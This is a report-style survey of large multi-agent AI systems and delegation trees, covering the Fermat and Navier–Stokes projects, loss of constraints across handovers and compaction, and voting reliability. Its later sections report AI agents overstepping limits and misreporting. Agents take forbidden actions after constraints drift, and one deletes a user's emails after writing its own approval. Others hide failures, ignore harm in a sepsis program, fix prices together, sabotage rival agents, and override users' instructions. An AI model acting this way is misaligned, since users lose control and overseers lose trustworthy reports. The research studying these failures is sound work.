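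The lead could not have supervised the helpers closely, because dividing the 28.7 hours equally would have given each helper 103 seconds of its time. The agents coordinated mainly through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Each agent wrote its proofs in its own copy of the code and submitted them to a common version, where an automatic grader checked them.

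Before the run, Anthropic gave the team:

- 60 statements to prove, made up of the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones, each with a one-line description
- the definitions that those statements use
- 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof

The 59 milestones matter most for judging how independent the team was. They correctly divided a very hard problem into stages, and the experiments with hints in the previous section suggested that a good split can greatly affect whether agents succeed. The 1,000 agents still had to find smaller steps between the milestones and write the proofs, but they did not have to discover the overall plan.

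The head start also makes it hard to tell how much the extra agents contributed to the speed. The newer team ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, while the August team used a model roughly comparable to the older Fable 5.1, and the two teams had different tools. Any of these differences could have saved time and tokens.

Anthropic had to solve ordinary engineering problems before it could run so many agents. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic then gave each agent its own isolated virtual machine with no internet access.

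During the run, software did jobs that a human supervisor might otherwise have done. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each with encouragement to keep going. A program called a classifier checked whether each command and file edit was acceptable before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed the team's actions, but not in real time. People had designed these controls but did not have to approve each step of the proof.

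### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Fermat teams checked a theorem that mathematicians already knew to be true, while OpenAI's agents worked on a question whose answer was unknown. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can. They constructed a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid and the fluid's total energy stays finite.

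OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in detail how the company organised the search. On 1 September 2026, its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In response, they set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message only others in their group.

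People made several decisions that shaped the outcome. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Solving A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, while solving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI assigned the two possibilities to separate groups of agents. It also assigned easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

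Nearly 100 agents answered the Euler question in about 50 hours, which surprised OpenAI. The researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training when it became available.

Later, the researchers used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to other groups in new prompts. The group that found the solution had received such prompts. People were therefore choosing and spreading ideas from the agents' own intermediate results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the 10,000 agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

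In a delegation tree, a parent agent might decide which approaches to drop, where to send more agents and which findings to share. In OpenAI's project, people made those decisions, at least at the top, but they needed an agent's help even to see what the groups had found. The agents sent 2.7 million messages during the 88-hour search on Navier–Stokes. Someone reading one message every ten seconds without a break would need over 300 days to read them all.

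About 10,000 agents were running at once in the group that found the solution. OpenAI does not say whether they started one another, how they divided the work, or how many levels of delegation there were. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a very large team of agents can make an original discovery, but much weaker evidence about recursive delegation.

The agents reached their solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI published both the Lean version and a conventional write-up for human readers. Lean checks the logic, so nobody has to trust the agents' judgement that the argument works or search their millions of messages for errors in it.

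Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they attempted, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual costs may differ, since the internal model has no public price.

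Other mathematicians may have contributed without knowing it. The rumour that prompted the project concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI recognises their priority on that problem. It says that its own Euler result concerns a different version, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. But it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. In light of the dispute, Axios asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

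### Large teams and single agents

Third Moment Research's finance runs with OpenAI in October 2026 were closer to the delegation in this report's opening example. They also involved 10,000 agents, but a main agent started many subagents. This made a very wide tree, though the subagents did not necessarily start agents of their own. Such a tree's output is also harder to check in finance, because no equivalent of Lean can establish that an analysis of a company or a market is sound.

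Harder work does not necessarily need more agents, despite what these projects might suggest. Around the same time, Anthropic was advising developers to fold subagents into one loop, so that a single agent does the work itself. Of 372 mathematical results from OpenAI, almost all came from a single agent.

Some of the large projects contain similar evidence. The Euler group was about a hundredth the size of the Navier–Stokes group, and its result persuaded OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. At Cursor, Lin credits one long-running agent with making video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster. Cursor accepted that code for release, while its large browser remained an experiment. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a result about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. Their agents worked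 together through Prove2Me, which gave them a good shared plan, but there were far fewer than 1,000 of them.

This doesn't mean that a single agent could have solved Navier–Stokes in four days. The 372 results may include many easier problems, and a long search with many possible approaches gives a large team plenty to do in parallel. Lin also became more optimistic about adding agents than Cursor had expected. But in two cases, extra agents were not enough without better organisation. Cursor's twenty equal agents did the work of two or three until the company changed how they shared it, and Anthropic's early Fermat agents failed until they had a reliable record of what remained to be proved.

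## What happens to the original goal as it passes down the tree?

The Fermat agents' goal fit on one line, and Lean would have rejected a proof of anything else. Most goals are less precise, and a subagent usually has only the information its parent passes on, as in the project that *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes.

### One constraint, three levels

Suppose the couple in the travel example had ended their request with "No buses, because one of us gets ill on them." The table shows what happens to that sentence as it passes down to the agent that plans the eastern half.

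| Agent | Text it works from | What remains of the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Root agent | "Six weeks by rail from Lisbon to Istanbul, for at most 6,000 euros. No buses, because one of us gets ill on them." | A ban, with its reason |
| Route agent (depth 1) | "Plan a 42-day rail route from Lisbon to Istanbul. The travellers would rather avoid buses." | A preference, without the reason |
| Agent for the eastern half (depth 2) | "Plan the journey from Vienna to Istanbul for days 22 to 42." | Nothing |

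The ban becomes a preference at the first handover, though the root agent only shortens the request. It disappears at the second because the route agent, which is planning a rail trip, assumes trains and doesn't mention them. When the agent for the eastern half finds no Sunday train, it has to guess whether a bus will do, and its instructions don't rule one out.

The route agent may then judge the plan by something easy to measure, such as arrival in Istanbul by day 42, even if it wrote its success criteria in advance. The bus passes that test, but the couple wanted a journey they could both bear.

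### What agents leave out and what they make up

Most omissions of this kind are hard to count, but *AppSci-Bench* (2026) counted one. In the system it describes, a lead agent hands coding to a subagent, and the finished program must use particular names for its input and output fields. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent had a required name but never passed it on. The true figure is probably higher, because this count excludes cases where the lead agent supplied the name only after the subagent had written the code. In compliance review tasks, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

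Agents drop some kinds of instruction much more often than others. When an agent's context window fills up, many harnesses have the model replace the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions with compaction and found 269 constraints that users had set beforehand. The next summary kept about 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The couple's ban on buses is of the last kind. The study covered single agents summarising their own histories, but a parent agent does much the same thing when it condenses a request for a subagent.

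Summaries also contain guesses. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction, an agent can't tell which entries record observations and which are the summariser's inferences. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that in web search tests, lead agents sometimes added unsupported details to the queries they handed down, though models also do this without delegation.

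Information also disappears on the way up the tree. In one case from *Lost in Delegation*, a subagent couldn't open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visitors. It didn't report this, so the lead agent kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. Similarly, the couple's itinerary included the bus but not the explanation for it.

### Williamson's model of control loss

Economists studied this problem in companies long before AI agents existed. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson argued that firms cannot grow indefinitely because the people at the top lose some control at every layer of management. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, which *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts. In one, eighteen people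 redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last one was recognisably a cat. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), language models similarly distorted a text more as the chain of translations grew longer, although tighter prompts and less random output reduced the effect.

Williamson's model has one central quantity, α (alpha), the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every handover, the fraction that survives h handovers is

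control = α^h.

With α = 0.9 and four handovers, this gives 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. (Williamson counts the top level too, so a firm with four handovers has five levels.) In the earlier tree of 11,111 agents, 90% are four handovers below the root. On this model, they would work with about two-thirds of the root's intent.

A wider tree needs fewer handovers. Reaching ten thousand leaf agents takes four handovers if each parent has ten subagents, but only two if each has a hundred. At α = 0.9, two handovers preserve 0.81. But a parent with a hundred subagents may brief each one less carefully, and if that lowered α to 0.81, two handovers would preserve only as much as four do at α = 0.9.

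*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents. If each handover loses 3% of the intent, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. Like the 0.9 above, the 3% is an illustration, not a measurement.

Some of Williamson's assumptions fit agents badly. Applying a single α to all intentions ignores the differences between them, and in the coding sessions prohibitions disappeared about six times as often as feature requirements. The 66% result is also an average, whereas an agent either receives a particular prohibition, such as the ban on buses, or doesn't.

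The model also assumes that nobody further down can recover what a manager has garbled. The economists Marris and Mueller disputed its conclusion with a model in which firms can grow without limit and lose no efficiency if monitoring works well. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject their argument because no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. That objection has less force for AI agents, since the harness can give every agent the original request. The couple's request is about two dozen words long, so adding it to every prompt in the tree would lengthen each one only slightly.

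### Passing on the original text

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how much it helps to pass on the full record. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, a player has to work out from four lamps how to set two dials and when to press two buttons. Liu compared a lone agent, which played eight rounds and remembered them all, with a chain of eight agents, which played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the lone agent gained from experience.

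Liu then looked for the cause in the ten worlds where each model lost most. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average scores out of 5 in the later rounds were:

| What the next agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, whose writer could read the records of all earlier rounds | 3.47 |
| The full records and no note | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because one agent played every round | 4.24 |

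Replacing the agent caused no loss. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries, and asking for better notes barely reduced it. A fact that was right in one of this model's notes was still right in the next 89% of the time, which happens to be close to the 0.9 in the example above. But when a fact was missing from one note, the next note contained it 14% of the time, because its writer had played another round. Williamson's formula has no term for such recovery. Liu's agents worked in sequence and passed on rules they had discovered, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what happens to a person's wishes as they pass down a tree.

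*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to the couple's problem. In its office scenarios, a reviewer agent correctly notes that an action needs an approval nobody has given. A model then writes a handover, and an executor agent decides what to do. When the handover stated the constraint directly, the constraint always survived and the executor never broke it. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2% of handovers no longer expressed a binding constraint, and the executor took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Often the handover still mentioned the missing approval, but as a formality to deal with later.

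Handovers that left the approval for someone further down the tree to handle, which invites diffusion of responsibility, weakened the constraint less often (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this gradual weakening "constraint drift". It differs from giving an AI system a badly chosen goal because the constraint was right when the work began.

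Sun and colleagues also restored the full constraint to 64 damaged handovers, which cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a separate test, adding only a "stop" label had the same effect, while adding only the missing requirement left the rate at 73.4%. So a parent agent should make clear that "no buses" is a prohibition, because mentioning the couple's travel sickness may not be enough. The exact rates depend on the set-up. The scenarios were synthetic, a single model response simulated the whole series of summaries, and the executor's instructions let it proceed unless it was explicitly blocked.

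An agent can violate a constraint even after it has been restated. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) re-created a reported incident in which an agent began deleting a user's emails after compaction. The simulated user never approved any deletion. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 continuations afterwards. Adding the constraint back reduced this to 13. In one of those 13, the agent itself wrote something that resembled an approval and then acted on it.

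### Errors that need no misunderstanding

An agent can understand its instructions perfectly and still make a mistake. Suppose a job has 100 subtasks, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability 0.99. If failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Repeating the work makes the whole job much more likely to succeed. Suppose three agents attempt each subtask independently and the majority answer is used. That answer is right if all three agents are right (0.99³ = 0.9703) or exactly two are (3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.0294), a total probability of 0.9997. The probability that all 100 subtasks succeed is then 0.9997^100, or about 97%.

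That figure holds only if the three agents fail independently. In the next table, each attempt still succeeds 99% of the time, but some failures have a common cause and affect all three attempts at once.

| Share of an agent's failures that all three agents share | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% |
| All | 37% |

Three copies of a model with the same prompt can fail together for many reasons. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that the most complete theory of reliability it identifies does not cover failures that agents share because of common training data. Letting agents see one another's answers can make the problem worse. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reach near-total agreement and correct almost none of their errors, while small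 models stay more independent.

Voting can correct one subagent's mistake, but not the parent's omission of a constraint, because every subagent receives the same incomplete instructions. If the route agent had started three agents for the eastern half, all three would have received the same sentence with no mention of buses, and they might well have all voted for the bus.

### Twenty edits in a row

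*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how errors build up over a long job. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every editing task has a reverse. For example, a model might split a charity's ledger into one file per expense category and then merge the files back in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so a program can measure the damage. Each of the 19 models tested did ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits.

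By the end, the models had lost half the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the best models in the test, had lost about a quarter. Developers have since released stronger models. Results varied widely by field, and 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing when working with Python code. Giving four models tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse.

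The damage mostly came in sudden jumps. About 80% of it came from round trips that each did at least 10 percentage points of damage, and about half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had no such failure. Williamson's constant rate of loss would describe this poorly. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% through the first round trip. If it had lost the same share every time, it would have had 56% left after ten, but it still had 71.5%.

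Microsoft, where the three researchers work, later published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test that uses a simplified harness and does not measure whether users get what they need. It gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%. Products can reduce the damage by checking each step and using tools made for the type of document.

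DELEGATE-52 also involves no delegation between agents. Each edit was a separate session in which the model received the document and a clear instruction directly. The benchmark tests for ordinary errors over a long sequence of edits, and a tree of agents could do better or worse.

### Whether a parent catches its subagents' errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Every arrangement had the same total budget. In the "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a final step only joined their answers together. In the "centralised" teams, an orchestrator handed out the work and checked the results.

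The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on token use in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't count wrong answers, and the difference in final results was much smaller. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks, independent teams on 63% and centralised teams on 54%.

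The orchestrator helped keep information from getting lost. Agents failed to use something already established in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents could study filings and news separately, but 50% worse at planning in Minecraft, where each step depended on the last. These results support having a parent check its subagents' work, but the teams had at most nine agents and only one layer below the orchestrator, so the results don't show what happens when the checker is itself a subagent.

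### Drift between agents

An agent can also move away from a goal that it received correctly, which researchers call goal drift. In tests of single agents, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that this happened mainly because the agents tended to continue patterns in their context, and that distance from the original instruction mattered less.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) extended this to work that one agent takes over from another. In a simulated stock market, recent models kept to their goal of maximising a fund's profits even under pressure to abandon it. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often did the same. This qualifies the advice to pass on full records, since a strong parent that reads a weaker subagent's whole transcript might pick up its mistakes.

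*Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that an agent may mistake a means for the end, for example by treating a thorough literature review as the purpose of a research project. Delegation makes this mistake easy because a subagent's whole assignment is a means to someone else's end, and its parent may never have told it what that end is.

Few experiments let subagents start their own subagents. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) allowed one to three layers with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and adding layers tended to lower scores and use more tokens. By contrast, the agents that Gandhi and colleagues trained to delegate made good use of extra layers in the crafting game. But a goal such as "make four planks" is complete in itself and can pass through ten handovers without losing anything. Both experiments scored task performance rather than how much of a person's intent reached the bottom of the tree, so α has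 still not been measured for real nested delegation.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a very long chain of agents can complete a task without an error. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used a separate agent for each move, all running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini.

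Every agent received the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the harness collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer gains a lead of k votes first with probability

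p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Suppose each answer has a 0.999 chance of being correct. With a single answer per move, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per move.

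Shared mistakes were a problem here too. The first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs of faulty reasoning.

MAKER avoided the loss of intent by giving all of its million-odd agents the same rules and strategy, word for word. But people had written that strategy and decided how to split the task, so the agents formed a long sequence rather than a delegation tree. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan, which they tested, from having the insight to devise one. They also ran early experiments in which agents multiplied large numbers by splitting the problem recursively and voting on how to split it, and they call the results promising.

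The method suits tasks that somebody can divide into small steps in advance, where each agent can see everything relevant and is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Votes are also easiest to count when each step has a single correct answer. The agent that adds up the cost of the couple's trip could work this way, but the agent choosing between a bus on Sunday and a train on Monday would also need the couple's original request.

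## Do well-behaved agents add up to a well-behaved group?

Even if every agent in the couple's tree had the original request, word for word, and did its best to follow it, the trip could still go wrong. The route agent might pick a night train out of Vienna while the lodging agent books a hotel in Vienna for the same night. Both have done good work, but neither can see what the other has done. The root agent could catch the clash by comparing the dates, but it may assume that a subagent has already done so.

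Developers mostly test a model's behaviour with one agent and one user. The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Researchers offer several explanations. Each agent may assume that another has checked the result. A reviewer running on the same model as the author can miss exactly what the author missed, so shared mistakes can defeat review just as they defeat voting. The important facts may be spread across so many agents that none sees them all. A harmful job can also consist of parts that each look harmless, so no single agent has a reason to refuse.

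*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams' solutions served business goals better but were less ethical, even though every agent ran on a model trained to behave well. Some of the same researchers then looked for the cause.

### Nine agents and a sepsis program

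In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the task, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

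No program could meet both goals. The test used records of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. Even treating only those 27 would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to miss and by how much.

The researchers gave the job to a single agent and, separately, to a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a manager agent split the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which could not message one another. A second task was to recommend 50 news articles from a pool of 90, half of which was misinformation. The agents had to attract at least 5 million views with at most 5% misinformation. This was also impossible, because the 50 most-viewed articles had only 4.3 million views in total, and 72% of them were misinformation.

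The table shows how far the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Claude model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

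Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Psychologists call it *diffusion of responsibility* when each witness to an emergency is less likely to help because others are there. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for something similar in the agents' transcripts. They had a model check whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, saw that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. The model had to support each finding with a quotation.

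With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, discover harm, or fix the harm they discovered. Some coders wrote that another agent should deal with the problem, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others noticed it but finished their module without comment.

Averaged over the five models, the single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. Statistical adjustment for whether each run included testing, discovery and an attempted fix shrank the gap to 3.9 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of it. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12.4 points to 10.4, a 16% reduction that could be due to chance.

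Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains most of the gap on one task and little of it on the other. Even the 84% isn't proof of cause and effect, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the testing and fixing. Something else about a run could have produced both the careful testing and the better program.

The coders' behaviour was partly sensible. Developers train agents to follow their instructions closely, and a coder that rewrote other agents' modules whenever it disagreed with them could also do damage. The problem in these teams was that no coder's assignment included the safety of the finished program.

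### Which remedies worked

Review did not consistently close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not consistently close the gap either, nor did telling coders to refer concerns to the manager.

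Two other changes helped more. In one, the manager named a single coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements before splitting up the work, and every coder received it. The table shows average gains over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
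| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on news were too uncertain to count as real effects. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable remedy, although it still left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points behind on the news task. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the sepsis program. The researchers infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules, while the lead took charge of the whole. Making one coder responsible worked much better than making all eight responsible, as one would expect if shared responsibility was the problem.

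A third set of tests included two layers of delegation. Teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to getting around sanctions. One team had eleven agents and no hierarchy. The other had twelve, led by a partner who delegated through four managers. A model scored each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7.

With Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 below a single agent and the hierarchical team 0.95 below. But many single-agent runs had no score. In the four scenarios with complete data, the order reversed, with the flat team 0.68 below and the hierarchical team 0.51 below. These results don't show whether the extra layer made behaviour better or worse. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the chain of delegation brought the team's score above the single agent's.

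All these agents were Claude models, and the two programming tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal. A team with compatible goals might show a smaller gap.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Working as a group can also help. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running on Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They had the same instructions and a shared forum, and each had its own machine. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that each searched an assigned part of the code and never communicated.

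| | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |

The two methods were about equally efficient at finding flaws in the core code, where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Overall, the coordinated group appears to have found three times as many flaws per token, but about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, and the coordinated group missed nine that the independent agents found. The coordinated agents' advantage was their freedom to choose where to search. They built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

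Searching for flaws suits a group because one agent's mistake seldom spoils another's work. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, where the parts had to fit together. A group of 80 agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few became part of the game. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicting changes mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

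Every version of the game was bad. Neither prescribing roles nor naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it made much difference. Separate roles helped Cursor's agents more, possibly because they were building a browser, which has a published specification, while agents building a game have to judge for themselves whether it is fun.

### Identical mistakes, price-fixing and turf wars

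Agents running on the same model often make the same choice even when thousands are available. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to get ahead by submitting requests automatically, many times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A group of agents doing this at once can bring down the system, whereas one person doing it would be a nuisance.

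Groups also had trouble combining their members' knowledge, and their discussions tended to settle on what everyone already knew. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent with every fact chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

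Agents sometimes cooperated too well. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods at the same cost to each seller, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Each agent was pursuing its assigned goal, but real customers would have paid more.

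The most hostile behaviour came from incompatible instructions. Three agents each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew the others existed. They soon took one another for saboteurs, and they locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved.

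With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful truces across models, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the fight, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

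### Tools and peers

Anthropic distinguishes between using another agent as a tool and dealing with it as a peer. An agent uses another as a tool when it sends a clearly defined prompt and gets back a clearly defined result. A peer is a long-lived agent with its own goals and no clear rank above or below the other. Agents are already good at using other agents as tools, but they often fail at dealing with them as peers.

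A delegation tree mostly resembles tool use. A subagent has no customers of its own and no lasting interest in beating its siblings, so the pricing game is weak evidence about an ordinary tree. Subagents become more like peers when they can message one another, edit the same files or draw on the same budget. For example, the couple's route agent and lodging agent share a budget of 6,000 euros, so each could spend money the other needs. A careless parent could also cause conflict by giving two subagents incompatible tasks.

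Using subagents as tools does not prevent diffusion of responsibility. The coders in the sepsis experiment were close to pure tools, since each handled one module and they exchanged no messages. A narrow assignment makes a subagent easy to use, but it also gives the subagent a reason to ignore everything outside that assignment.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that were clearly peers, because each served a different user. When the agents shared a computing budget, teams running on Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent that served everyone. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

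In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents failed to get some urgent patients an appointment in time, and missing information was often not the cause. When the facts about a patient had arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew all of them in 80% of the failures. Giving the agents firmer instructions to book the patient and act on what they heard helped raise the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

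A delegation tree has an advantage over such teams because its root agent already represents the person's overall goal and can settle conflicts between branches. But putting one agent in charge does not always help. Paliskara and colleagues found that a team lead improved the use of the shared computing budget. For group food orders and bookings, however, letting only a lead complete the purchase worked no better than running the task again. A software check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages did help with those tasks.

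### Reorganising the same agents

The strongest evidence that organisation matters comes from mathematics. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a field, Agent Management Science, that borrows from research on human organisations. They tested the approach with the model GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level questions. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a team that worked in phases solved 18 (78%).

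Like people in groups, agents that work together from the start tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which the researchers call an idea basin. The phased design addresses this by exploring alternatives and having a team check each promising answer. With only 23 problems, each counts for more than four percentage points, but a gain of ten problems is still large.

On another benchmark, ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement gained up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task. A single agent can also do better than several. *Do More Agents Help?* (Tao Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, all with the older model GPT-4.1 and the same tools. Five of the six scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower than the single agent.

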